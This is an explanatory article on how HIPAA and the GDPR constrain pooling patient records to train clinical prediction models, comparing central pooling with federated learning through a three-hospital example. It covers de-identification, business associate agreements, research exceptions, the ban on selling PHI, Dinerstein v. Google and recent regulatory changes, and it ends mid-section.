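# HIPAA, the GDPR and machine learning on patient data: the limits on pooling records and the case for distributed training

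## Patient records, two privacy laws and two ways to train a model

Hospitals, universities and companies train machine-learning models on patient records to predict, for example, which patients will develop an infection after surgery. These models usually improve when they learn from several hospitals' records, but pooling those records is subject to privacy law. In the United States the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), in particular the Privacy Rule that the government made under it. In the European Union it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Both laws allow hospitals to pool records but set conditions on who may do it, for what purpose and in what form. Some developers try to meet those conditions, while others leave the records where they are and send the model to each hospital.

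### Three hospitals and one model

In a hypothetical case, three hospitals want to train one model that predicts a complication of a certain operation, such as a serious infection in the month after surgery. Hospital A has the records of 6,000 patients who had the operation, Hospital B has 3,000 and Hospital C has 1,000. If 2% of patients get the complication, A has 120 cases to learn from, B has 60 and C has 20.

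Twenty cases are a problem for C even before training starts, because C has to hold back some patients to test the model. If it holds back a fifth, the test group contains four patients with the infection. A model that catches three of the four has a detection rate of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, so C learns almost nothing about whether the model works. A fifth of the patients from all three hospitals would include 40 with the infection. Catching 30 of them gives the same 75% rate with an interval of about 59% to 87%, which is still wide but narrow enough to be of some use to a surgeon.

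Hospital A has more cases but a different problem: its patients were all treated in the same wards, by staff with the same habits. Suppose A's nurses order a particular blood test only when they already suspect an infection. A model trained at A will learn that having a test result at all predicts infection. This pattern is useless at B, where every patient gets the test on the second day. Adding records from B might fix the problem, but adding another 6,000 from A would not.

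### Weights and training

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A tiny model for the infection starts from −2.5, adds 0.3 for each decade of the patient's age over 50, and adds 0.8 if the patient has diabetes. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns the total into a probability. For a 70-year-old with diabetes, the total is −2.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = −1.1, which gives a 25% risk.

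Training is the procedure that sets the weights. The computer makes a prediction for a patient whose outcome the hospital already knows, measures the error, and adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Suppose the 70-year-old did get the infection, so the prediction was 0.75 too low. In this kind of model, each weight changes by the error times the patient's value for that feature times a small step size that the developer picks. With a step size of 0.01, the diabetes weight rises from 0.8 to 0.8075, the age weight from 0.3 to 0.315, and the starting number from −2.5 to −2.4925. The computer then moves on to the next patient, and after the last one it goes through them all again. In practice, it usually averages over a batch of patients before each adjustment. Large neural networks do the same with millions or billions of weights. Once training ends, the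 developer can usually delete every record and the model still runs on its weights alone.

There are two ways to train a model on records from three hospitals. In pooling, the hospitals copy their records into one place and a developer trains the model there. In distributed training, or federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends out only model updates. These are either gradients (the direction and size of the adjustments to the model's weights) or the changed weights themselves. A coordinator then combines the updates.

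The full pipeline has seven stages, and the two methods differ in what crosses a hospital's boundary at each.

| Stage | What happens | What changes hands in pooling | What changes hands in distributed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Each hospital records care as it gives it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Combine | Someone brings the three sets of records together | Records go to the pool | Nothing; the stage drops out |
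| Clean | Someone fixes errors and makes units and codes match | Nothing more | A shared format goes to the hospitals |
| Train | The computer adjusts the weights | Nothing more | The model goes out and updates come back, many times |
| Test | Someone checks predictions on patients held back from training | Nothing more | The model goes out and scores come back |
| Release | Doctors start to use the model | The model goes to its users | The model goes to its users |
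| Retrain | New patients arrive and practice changes | New records go to the pool | The model goes out and updates come back |

In *Algorithms that remember*, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) described a growing trade in models and two ways to release them. A firm can keep the model on its own servers and answer queries over the internet, or it can hand over the whole package, including the weights. They noted that buyers may prefer the package when the queries themselves are sensitive, as with medical records.

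### HIPAA: certain organisations and their contractors

If the three hospitals are in Ohio, HIPAA applies to them because they are covered entities. The eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, the current online text of the federal regulation, defines a covered entity as a health plan, a clearing house that converts health data between formats, or a health care provider who sends health information electronically in connection with a standard transaction such as an insurance claim. Almost any hospital that bills insurers will qualify.

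A business associate is an outside person or company that handles protected health information on a covered entity's behalf, for instance to analyse data. Its subcontractors are also business associates, and one covered entity can be a business associate of another. Hospital A could therefore host the pool as a business associate of B and C. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires a written contract or similar arrangement that sets out the business associate's work, and holds the business associate directly liable for complying with some of the rules.

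The information these organisations have to protect is called protected health information (PHI). It concerns someone's past, present or future health, care or payment for care, and it either identifies the person or gives a reasonable basis to believe it could be used to identify them. HHS guidance gives a hospital bill as an example. A report that a health plan's members are 45 years old on average is not PHI, and neither is a name in a phone book, since nothing there connects the name to health.

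HIPAA applies only to covered entities and their business associates. A start-up that collects heart readings directly from its customers, with no hospital or insurer involved, can hold very intimate data that HIPAA doesn't cover, though state laws may still apply. This gap comes from the statute. When commenters raised the definition of a covered entity, HHS replied that it has jurisdiction only over health plans, clearing houses and providers who transmit data in HIPAA's standard transactions. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* page reproduces that response. HHS also enforces HIPAA. Its Secretary can impose civil money penalties, and its Office for Civil Rights can act against business associates as well as covered entities, as the trade site HIPAA Guide's *Who Does HIPAA Apply To?* explains.

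### The GDPR: the data, whoever holds them

In Belgium, the same hospitals would be subject to the European Union's GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which applies to personal data. Article 4 defines this as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The GDPR applies equally to a hospital, an advertising firm and the heart-reading start-up if they hold such data. It also covers a firm outside the EU that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

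The controller is whoever decides the purposes and means of processing, alone or jointly with others, and a processor is whoever handles the data on a controller's behalf. If hospitals A, B and C agree to build the infection model and rent a cloud company's computers to do it, the hospitals are likely to be joint controllers and the cloud company their processor. "Processing" is a very broad term that includes collecting, storing, consulting, using, combining and even erasing data.

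Health data get extra protection as one of the GDPR's special categories, alongside genetic data, religion, political opinions and a few others. Article 9 prohibits processing them, with a list of exceptions that begins with the patient's explicit consent. Each member state has an independent supervisory authority that enforces the GDPR, and these authorities agree on common guidance in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

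The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which build on a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, give the example of a hospital that sends an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. Because the institute decides for itself what to do with the excerpts, whether they are personal data in its hands depends on whether it could identify the patients by means it is reasonably likely to use. If the institute were working on the hospital's behalf, what the hospital knows would decide the matter, and the excerpts would be personal data for both. A cloud company that trains the model for the three hospitals therefore handles personal data even if it could never name a patient.

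The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The GDPR's definition of personal data, on which the draft relies, may also change. The European Commission proposed narrowing it in November 2025. The member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

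### One record in four forms

"De-identified" is a legal category under HIPAA, while "pseudonymised" and "anonymous" are two separate categories under the GDPR, though people often use the three terms interchangeably. The table below shows the record of the 70-year-old from the training example, here called Maria Keller. The last column assumes that a European hospital held the same record.

| Form | The record | Under HIPAA | Under the GDPR |
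|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria Keller, record no. 448201, born 14 January 1956, ZIP 43215, surgery 2 February 2026, diabetes, infection | PHI | Personal data |
| Pseudonymised | Patient P-0917, born 14 January 1956, ZIP 43215, surgery 2 February 2026, diabetes, infection (the hospital keeps a separate list that links P-0917 to her name) | PHI | Personal data for the hospital and its processors |
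| De-identified | Born 1956, ZIP 432, surgery 2026, diabetes, infection | Not PHI | Depends on who holds it and what else they can get |
| Anonymous | Of 900 patients aged 65 to 74 with diabetes, 36 had the infection | Not PHI | Not personal data, so long as nobody can realistically work back to a person |

The de-identified row follows the simpler of HIPAA's two methods, which requires removing 18 listed kinds of identifier. The hospital removes names and record numbers, reduces dates to the year, and keeps the first three digits of the ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify her. The GDPR has no such list, and its test is whether anyone could identify her by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

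The same row can be de-identified under HIPAA and still be personal data under the GDPR. HIPAA lets a hospital add a code to a de-identified record so that it can find the patient again, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the key to itself. If a hospital in Ohio adds "P-0917" to the third row on those terms, the row is still de-identified. In Belgium the row would be pseudonymised, and it would still be personal data for the hospital that holds the key.

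Neither law requires zero risk of re-identification. HHS accepts that properly de-identified data still carry a very small risk, and the EDPB asks that the likelihood be insignificant in reality. But the EDPB applies that standard to every person in the file. If the likelihood is insignificant for 9,990 of the 10,000 patients but not for the other ten, the hospitals should treat the whole dataset as containing personal data.

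### Two disputes

The first dispute is whether sending the computation to the data solves the legal problem of moving the data. Distributed training removes the "combine" stage, and with it the copy of 10,000 records on somebody else's server, but both laws regulate more than copying. Training inside Hospital A is still processing under the GDPR, and the law firm Morgan Lewis advises that processing health data within an AI system may count as a "use" that HIPAA regulates. HIPAA also counts giving an outsider access to the data as disclosure, even if no file leaves the building.

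The update itself can also reveal patient data. Maria Keller's record changed the tiny model's age weight by 0.015 and its starting number by 0.0075. Dividing the first change by the second gives 2, so she is two decades over 50. The diabetes weight changed by exactly as much as the starting number, so she has diabetes. Real updates blend many patients and many more weights, which makes it harder to work out such details. The legal argument depends heavily on how much harder it is.

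The second dispute is whether the finished model is personal data. Lawyers have traditionally treated models as intellectual property. Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that some models should count as personal data, because attackers had shown that they could partly reconstruct training data from a model or work out whether a particular person was in the training set. They compared a vulnerable model to a pseudonymised dataset, with the attacker's other information serving as the key. They cautioned that they knew of no documented attack outside research. If they are right about the law, it matters most when the model is released, a step that pooling and distributed training share. A hospital that kept all its records on site could still disclose patient data by releasing the model.

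## What HIPAA allows when hospitals pool records

Under § 164.502 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), a covered entity or business associate may not use or disclose PHI except as the Privacy Rule permits or requires. A "use" happens inside the organisation that holds the records, while a "disclosure" involves someone outside it. The rule requires a hospital to disclose PHI only when patients ask for their own records or when HHS is checking compliance. For anything else, the hospital needs either a permission listed in the rule or the patient's signed authorisation.

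HIPAA's list of permitted uses doesn't include training a model. HHS wrote most of the list between 2000 and 2002, with billing, quality reviews and medical studies in mind, so hospitals have to fit training into one of those categories. Whether it fits depends mostly on the purpose of the training, so running the same code on the same records can be lawful for one purpose and unlawful for another.

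### Treatment, payment and health care operations

Section 164.506 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lets a hospital use PHI for treatment, payment and health care operations without asking the patient. The eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* defines all three terms.

Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing a patient's care. Running the finished infection model on someone who has just had surgery clearly counts as treatment. Training the model on last year's patients fits the definition poorly, because most of them have gone home and the training does nothing for their care. Payment means billing, claims and similar work, so it might cover a model that catches errors in the hospital's bills, but not the infection model.

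HIPAA lets a hospital use patient records for health care operations, which include quality assessment and improvement, evaluating outcomes, developing clinical guidelines and patient safety work. If Hospital A trains an infection model on its own records so that its nurses can watch high-risk patients more closely, it is improving its own care and doesn't need signed authorization from patients or approval from a review board.

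HIPAA counts quality studies as health care operations only if obtaining "generalizable knowledge" is not their primary purpose. If it is, the studies are research, which the regulation defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, and different permissions apply.

The legal test for "generalizable" knowledge concerns the purpose of the project. Any useful model must generalise in the statistical sense, because it has to work on patients it has not seen, but a hospital can build one without setting out to add to medical knowledge. A project to lower A's own infection rate is operations, while one by A's surgeons to find out which patients anywhere get infections after this procedure is research, even if both run the same code.

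A project's purpose can also change, as when a hospital starts an internal review and then finds something other hospitals would want to know. HHS anticipated this when it issued the Privacy Rule in 2000, and advised hospitals to document the change of purpose so that they could show the original use was lawful. A hospital that had planned a journal article from the start would find it harder to classify the project as health care operations.

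Section 164.506 also lets one covered entity disclose PHI for another's operations, but only if both have or had a relationship with the patient, the information concerns that relationship, and the purpose is one of a limited set that includes quality improvement. Suppose 150 of Hospital C's 1,000 surgical patients have also been treated at A. C could send A the relevant records of those 150, about three of whom would have had infections, but not those of the other 850.

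HIPAA restricts pooling much less for a large hospital chain than for three unconnected hospitals of the same total size. Section 164.105 lets legally separate covered entities designate themselves as a single covered entity if one company owns or controls them all. If A, B and C belonged to the same chain, combining their records for quality improvement could be an internal use. Independent hospitals that run a joint quality programme may qualify as an "organized health care arrangement", whose members can share PHI for the arrangement's operations.

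These permissions apply equally to almost all PHI. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* notes that even genetic information gets no extra protection. The main exception is psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps separate from the rest of the record. Hospitals usually need the patient's authorisation to use or share them.

### What "data aggregation" covers

HHS added data aggregation to the final rule, giving unconnected hospitals a way to compare their results without meeting the shared-patient condition. The proposed rule did not define the term, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. HHS's example was a state hospital association that combines its members' data to help them compare their quality and efficiency.

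HIPAA defines data aggregation narrowly, as a business associate combining the PHI it holds for one covered entity with the PHI it holds for another, to permit analyses that relate to "the health care operations of the respective covered entities". The business associate must hold all the PHI in that role, so records it received as a researcher or bought from a data broker do not qualify. The analyses must relate to the operations of the hospitals that supplied the records, and research does not count as operations.

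Under § 164.504(e), which Bricker Graydon reproduces, a business associate agreement between a hospital and its contractor "may permit" data aggregation services. If the agreement does not mention them, the contractor cannot combine that hospital's records with anyone else's.

In the three-hospital case, suppose a vendor builds a shared model for A, B and C. Each hospital signs a business associate agreement that describes the work and permits data aggregation. The vendor combines the 10,000 records, trains a model on the 200 infections, and gives all three hospitals the model and a report comparing their infection rates. The hospitals use the model to decide which patients to monitor after surgery. This is similar to HHS's example of a hospital association, but with a more complicated analysis, and HIPAA allows it without patients' authorisation.

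If C's agreement lacked the aggregation clause, C's 1,000 records would have to stay out of the pool. The vendor could still train on the other 9,000, which contain 180 infections. Even with all three clauses in place, the vendor cannot pass B's patient records to A. HHS said that one member of the hospital association could likewise see another's PHI only if some other permission allowed it. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if feasible.

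### The vendor's second model

The shared model works well, so the vendor wants to train a larger one on the same pooled records and sell it to 50 other hospitals.

The vendor's contracts almost certainly don't allow this, and rewriting them may not be enough. Under § 164.504(e), an agreement may not authorise a business associate to use PHI in a way that would break the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it. One of the two exceptions, data aggregation, does not fit because a product for 50 other hospitals serves the vendor's business and those hospitals' operations, with at most a side benefit to the operations of A, B and C.

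The vendor's best reply is that A, B and C will also use the new model, so the analysis would "relate to" their operations, and the definition doesn't say it must relate only to them. This argument has some force if the three hospitals asked for the larger model and the sales came later, but very little if the vendor designed the product for sale and gave the hospitals a copy afterwards. A hospital that accepted it would risk HHS deciding that a definition written for comparing hospitals doesn't cover product development.

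The other exception lets a business associate use PHI for its own "proper management and administration". The phrase plausibly covers activities such as keeping accounts and securing its systems. Some vendors would stretch it to cover improving their products, but if it covered building new products for other customers, the limits on data aggregation would restrict almost nothing.

The vendor could instead sell a copy of the first model without using the records again. It would then have no second round of training to justify, so the HIPAA question would be whether the model's weights are PHI.

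If the vendor does want to train again, four routes could rescue the project.

| Route | Who has to agree | What the vendor can receive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation (§ 164.508) | Every patient | Whatever the signed form describes | Reaching 10,000 people |
| Waiver of authorisation (§ 164.512(i)) | A review board and each hospital | The identifiable records that the research needs | Showing that the research needs PHI at all |
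| Limited data set (§ 164.514(e)) | Each hospital | Records without direct identifiers, but with dates and ZIP codes | The work has to count as research |
| De-identification (§ 164.514(a)–(b)) | Each hospital | Records that are no longer PHI | Losing detail that the model could have used |

#### Authorisation

An authorisation is a signed form that states what information will be disclosed, by whom, to whom and for what purpose, and when the permission expires. For research, the form can say that the permission never expires. Patients can revoke it in writing, though this does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. If every patient signs an authorisation, the hospital can share the records with the vendor even though the vendor's purpose is commercial.

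Signatures are hard to collect because some patients will have moved or died, and others will ignore the letter. If 60% sign, and infected patients are as likely to sign as anyone else, the pool falls from 200 infections to about 120. But patients who had a bad time in hospital could be more eager to help or less willing to trust the hospital, and either way the model would learn from an unrepresentative group.

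#### A waiver from a review board

For research, an institutional review board (the committee that reviews studies on human subjects) or a privacy board can waive authorisation. Under § 164.512(i), the board must find that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without PHI, and that the risk to patients' privacy is no more than minimal. To support the finding on risk, the researchers need a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as the research allows, and a written assurance that they will not reuse the PHI or pass it on, with a few exceptions such as other permitted research.

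The vendor could probably show that writing to 10,000 patients is impracticable, but it would have more trouble showing that it needs PHI. A board may well ask why an infection model needs patients' names, and if the vendor has no good answer, it should request a less identifiable dataset. Waivers are more useful when researchers have to link records, for example to match A's surgical patients with readmissions at B, because matching often requires names and dates of birth.

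The vendor also has to show that it is doing research, which the regulation defines as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The definition doesn't mention profit or publication, so a company can do research, but a project whose results will stay inside a proprietary product fits it poorly. The vendor's case would be stronger if it tested a hypothesis under a written protocol and published the model's performance.

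#### The limited data set

A limited data set falls between full records and de-identified ones. The hospital removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, including names, street addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. It can keep dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes. Maria Keller's entry could look just like the pseudonymised row in the earlier table and would still be PHI.

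Hospitals can disclose a limited data set for research, public health or health care operations without patients' authorisation or a HIPAA waiver. Other rules on human subjects may still require review by an institutional review board, especially if the government funds the work. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that lists the permitted uses and who may have the data. The recipient must also promise to safeguard the data, to report any use outside the agreement, and not to identify or contact the patients. Before receiving the limited data set under this agreement, the recipient can prepare it as the hospitals' business associate.

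Dates are useful to a model that predicts infection within a month of surgery, so the limited data set, which can include them, is attractive. Removing names from free-text notes is harder than removing them from structured fields, because a hospital can simply delete a "name" column but has to search every note for remarks such as "Mrs Keller's daughter Anna called".

The agreement is the main protection after disclosure, because a company that receives a limited data set purely as a researcher is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. If the company broke the agreement, the hospital could stop sending data and sue for breach of contract. The Federal Trade Commission might also act under consumer protection law. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Data Privacy* gives the example of GoodRx, a drug-discount company that the commission fined $1.5 million in 2023 for sharing users' health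 information after promising not to.

#### De-identification

The last route is to de-identify the records, which takes them out of HIPAA. Creating de-identified data is a health care operation, and HHS says a business associate may do it only if its agreement says so. Once the records are properly de-identified, the vendor can use them for any purpose that other laws allow, including building a commercial model. This makes a de-identification clause one of the most valuable parts of a vendor's contract, and a hospital that signs a standard form without reading it may have already agreed to such a model.

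### The minimum necessary standard

Once hospitals have a permission to use PHI, the minimum necessary standard in § 164.502(b) governs how much they may use. A hospital and any business associate working for it must make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum needed for the purpose. The standard applies to operations and to research under a waiver, but not to disclosures for treatment or to anything the patient has authorised.

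A developer of a traditional model can comply without much trouble. The infection model needs the patient's age, diabetes status, type of surgery, some blood test results and the outcome, but not names or an old psychiatric diagnosis.

Large neural networks make this harder because developers often don't know in advance which parts of the record will help, so they prefer to train on all of it. Under section 164.514(d), a hospital may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary. A possible gain in accuracy is a weak justification. A better one would be a pilot on Hospital A's own patients showing that a model with the full record catches, say, 33 of 40 infections in the test group while a model with 20 chosen fields catches 30. Even this might not be enough, because a difference of three in 40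 cases could easily be chance, and the regulation doesn't specify how many more infections a model must catch to justify using the extra data.

When a review board has approved the research, the hospital may reasonably rely on the board's documentation that the requested data is the minimum necessary. For health care operations, no outside body has to approve the request, so the hospital decides what is necessary and must defend that decision if HHS asks.

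### The ban on selling PHI

A disclosure that HIPAA would otherwise allow can become unlawful if the discloser is paid for it. A covered entity or business associate may not sell PHI unless each patient signs an authorisation stating that the seller will be paid. The rule defines a sale as a disclosure for which the seller receives remuneration, directly or indirectly, from or on behalf of the recipient in exchange for the PHI. HHS said in 2013 that remuneration includes benefits in kind, and that licensing the data or charging for access can count as a sale even if ownership isn't transferred.

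The ban on selling PHI has an exception for research under a waiver or with a limited data set, but the hospital can receive only a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data. If Hospital B spends $20,000 in staff time preparing its 3,000 records, the vendor can pay it up to $20,000, but not a share of the profits. The ban doesn't cover the fee that the hospitals pay the vendor for the first model, because they are paying their own contractor. It doesn't cover de-identified data either, because they are not PHI.

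The vendor is more likely to offer the hospitals free use of the finished model than to pay them cash. The question of whether free use counts as remuneration came up in *Dinerstein v. Google*, a lawsuit over a real training project.

### Dinerstein v. Google

The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google several years of patient records for research on predicting events such as deaths and readmissions. *Scalable and Accurate Deep Learning with Electronic Health Records* (Rajkomar et al., 2018) reports the results. According to the paper, the records were de-identified, except that the Chicago data, which also included free-text notes with identifiers removed, kept dates of service. Because of those dates, the Chicago records did not meet the requirements of HIPAA's simpler de-identification method.

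Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed at the hospital twice in 2015, sued the university and Google in 2019 on behalf of the hospital's patients. He argued that Google could identify the patients by matching dates in the records with the location data it collects from phones. He also argued that the university had in effect sold the records, because the agreement gave the university a perpetual licence to use the trained models for its own research.

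HIPAA gives patients no right to sue (Budhraja, 2026, *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*), so Dinerstein relied on Illinois law, including breach of contract, consumer fraud and invasion of privacy. HIPAA entered the case through the contract claim, which rested on the hospital's promises to patients about how it would handle their records.

The university could argue that it had disclosed the records for research, that they resembled a limited data set because they had dates but no names, and that its agreement with Google forbade re-identification. But the federal district court in Chicago accepted that the licence could plausibly be remuneration, in which case the research exception, which allows only a cost-based fee, would not protect the university. The court still dismissed the suit in September 2020 because Dinerstein had not shown the economic loss that Illinois law requires. It rejected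 his theories that he had overpaid for his care or that the university owed him something for the use of his data.

In July 2023 the federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on a different ground, that Dinerstein had no standing to sue. He had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to, and the agreement prohibited Google from trying. The court found the risk that Google might someday identify him too speculative to count as an injury. It therefore did not need to decide whether the records were properly stripped of identifiers or whether a licence to a model is payment for PHI.

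Google and the university won the case, but their win is weak evidence that such deals comply with HIPAA, because the only court to consider the sale question thought the patient had a plausible point. The outcome does show that a patient can do little without proof of harm, which leaves enforcement mostly to HHS. In the three-hospital example, a cautious lawyer would tell A, B and C to pay a fair price for the second model or to give the vendor only de-identified records.

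### The November 2026 amendments

HHS published amendments to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, the GAO's report to Congress on the new rule. Hospitals have until July 2027 to comply. HHS's stated aim is to remove obstacles to care coordination and to patients' access to their own records. Most of the changes described in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) concern access. For example, the deadline for answering a patient's request falls from 30 days to 15.

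The new permission in § 164.506(c)(6) is for coordinating the care of individuals, so it does not cover training a model on 10,000 past patients, even though it sounds like the change most relevant to pooling. Gayed (2026) explains in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records* that it lets covered entities disclose PHI without authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and similar bodies. For example, a health plan could tell a housing agency about a diabetic patient who keeps missing appointments because of a housing problem.

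According to Morrison Foerster (2020), HHS also proposed in its original proposal to widen "health care operations" to cover all care coordination and case management by health plans, whether for one patient or a whole population, and to exempt individual-level coordination from the minimum necessary standard. Neither change would help an infection model much, because hospitals could already use PHI for quality improvement and the exemption would not cover population-wide analysis.

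None of these accounts reports a change to data aggregation, research waivers, limited data sets or the ban on sales, so the three hospitals should expect the same limits in 2027. Pennic reports that the rule gives organisations extra time to revise some existing business associate agreements. If the hospitals are revising theirs, that may be a convenient time to check the terms on aggregation and de-identification.

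### S.3097 and a possible rule on AI training

Congress may eventually tell HHS to address AI directly. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced S.3097, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, in November 2025. It would mainly protect health information that HIPAA does not cover, such as data in consumer apps, but one section concerns the minimum necessary standard and also applies to PHI.

The bill as introduced required HHS only to publish guidance on how the standard applies to AI, and a Senate HELP Committee summary describes that version. The committee then replaced the whole text, voted 22–0 to advance it on 30 July 2026 and reported it on 4 August. Under the reported text, which Budhraja quotes at length, HHS "shall promulgate regulations" within a year of enactment, in coordination with the Food and Drug Administration and the national health IT coordinator. Unlike guidance, the regulations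 would be binding, and they would cover information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a machine-learning model.

The bill does not specify what the regulations should require. HHS could decide that a developer may use full records if it documents why, which would make large pooled datasets easier to defend. It could also require developers to justify each type of data before training starts, which would be a serious burden for models that learn from the whole record. Because the bill mentions operating a model as well as training one, the rule might limit how much of a patient's record a hospital feeds to a finished model.

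The bill would leave stricter state laws in place, as HIPAA does, so a hospital would still have to check both federal and state law. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. A senator would then have to reintroduce it.

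## What the GDPR requires of anyone who pools patient records

A hospital that wants to pool records has to pass two tests under the GDPR, whereas HIPAA requires it to find one permission that fits. Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. In a 2023 case about a German medical service that had assessed its own employee's fitness for work, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a controller with an exception under Article 9 still needs a basis under Article 6.

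The results depend on where each hospital is, so suppose the three are now in different countries. Hospital A, a private hospital in Germany, has 6,000 patients. Hospital B, a public university hospital in Sweden, has 3,000, and Hospital C, still in Ohio, has 1,000. They want to copy all 10,000 records to a server at A and train the infection model there. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which the board adopted in April as a draft for public comment, cover most of the questions they would face.

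### A legal basis under Article 6

The EDPB names four legal bases that matter for research: consent, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest and legitimate interest. Which one a hospital uses depends partly on what kind of organisation it is.

Hospital B is public, so its legal basis would probably be the public interest. An EU or national law has to give it the research task, though the law can authorise research in a whole field without saying how to do it. Private organisations can also use this basis if the law covers them. B cannot rely on legitimate interest, because the GDPR does not let public authorities use that basis when performing their tasks.

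Hospital A would probably choose legitimate interest. This has three conditions, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) restate for AI developers. A must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to do so, and the patients' interests and rights must not take precedence. Preventing infections easily meets the first condition. On the third, the EDPB accepts that genuine research often carries significant weight, even if a company does it for profit. A can improve its position with safeguards, but only ones the law does not already require, so a mandatory impact assessment would not count.

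Hospitals that run a project together can rely on different legal bases. But if Hospital C were a state hospital with a research duty under Ohio law, that duty would not count as a public-interest task, because the EDPB recognises only tasks that European law assigns.

### An exception under Article 9

Explicit consent is the exception that depends least on national law. The EDPB allows "broad" consent to an area of research, such as oncology, when nobody yet knows the individual projects, but considers consent to "scientific research" in general too vague. The alternative is "dynamic" consent, in which the hospital asks patients again for each project. In one of the EDPB's examples, a network of university hospitals makes coded treatment records available for research. Patients agree to a range of named medical disciplines, an ethics committee approves every project, and a website lists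 the projects. After five years, the hospitals stop adding a patient's new records unless the patient agrees again.

Patients must be free to refuse, so a hospital cannot make treatment conditional on consent to unrelated research. They can also withdraw consent later, after which the hospital must stop using their records and delete or anonymise them unless it has another lawful basis. Bürgler notes in *Federated Learning* that a controller which loses consent may not be able to switch to legitimate interest, since asking for consent implies that the patient is in control, so a hospital that asks should be ready to accept a refusal. A signed research participation form, which medical ethics may require, does not always meet the GDPR's conditions for explicit consent.

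Two other exceptions cover care and public health. The care exception, Article 9(2)(h), covers diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. The processing must be based on EU or national law or a contract with a health professional, and the people handling the data must be under a duty of secrecy. This exception clearly covers running the finished model on a patient. Hospital A might also rely on it to study its own infection rates, if German law treats that as managing a health service, but building a model from three hospitals' records is much less directly connected to any patient's care. The public health exception, Article 9(2)(i), covers matters such as cross-border epidemics and high standards of quality and safety in health care. An infection model is obviously relevant to safety, but the exception requires a law that provides for the processing. A national agency with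 a statutory duty to monitor hospital infections may be covered by such a law, but three hospitals that simply agreed to work together probably are not.

That leaves scientific research, under Article 9(2)(j). This fits the infection model best, but a hospital must also point to an EU or national law that permits the research, is proportionate to its aim and provides specific measures to protect patients. If no such law covers the project, the EDPB advises asking for explicit consent.

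### What counts as research

The GDPR has no definition of scientific research, so the EDPB proposes six factors. The work should:

- follow a systematic method
- meet the field's ethical standards
- aim at results that others can check
- be independent
- aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- have the potential to contribute something new or apply existing knowledge in a new way

A project that meets all six can be presumed to be research. One that misses some of them needs a justification.

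A project can count as research even if it is run for profit. The EDPB gives the example of an AI start-up that studies bias in generative models with a university, submits to ethical review and publishes the results. The start-up can also use the findings commercially. A retailer's analysis of its own customers for marketing does not count as research. The infection model would probably qualify if the hospitals wrote a protocol, obtained ethical approval and published the model's performance. The vendor's second model, which it wanted to sell to 50 other hospitals, would have a much weaker claim if the vendor kept its methods and results secret.

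The GDPR gives a European hospital a reason to describe its project as research, because the regulation relaxes its limits on purpose and storage for research and may allow an exception under Article 9. HIPAA gives an American hospital the opposite incentive, because the hospital has fewer requirements to meet if it can describe the project as health care operations. Hospitals A, B and C have to describe the same project honestly under both laws. They would probably do best to call it research, with C sending a limited data set.

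### Why the answer changes at the border

Because Article 9(2)(j) depends on a law, the same project can be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another. The EDPB lists provisions from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland, Italy and Sweden as examples, but it has not reviewed them and its guidelines do not apply them. The European Health Data Space, a recent EU regulation, contains another such provision.

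Section 27(1) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets researchers use health data without consent if the processing is necessary and their interests substantially outweigh the patient's. A German hospital would make that judgement itself and defend it if a regulator asked. Under Sweden's act on the ethical review of research involving humans, a Swedish hospital would need approval from an outside body before it started. Section 10 of Denmark's Data Protection Act requires the research to be of significant importance to society, and the data protection authority must give permission before anyone discloses the data for processing outside the GDPR's territorial scope. A Danish hospital could therefore find it considerably harder to join a pool in Ohio than to join one in Germany.

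The rules also vary because Article 9(4) lets member states impose further conditions on genetic, biometric and health data. The EDPB stresses that these conditions can apply whichever Article 6 basis a hospital uses. Some German states have their own rules on what hospitals may do with patient records, so A's lawyers would need to check state law as well as federal law. For a pool that draws on ten countries, this checking may be a bigger obstacle than anything in the GDPR itself.

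### What a central copy strains

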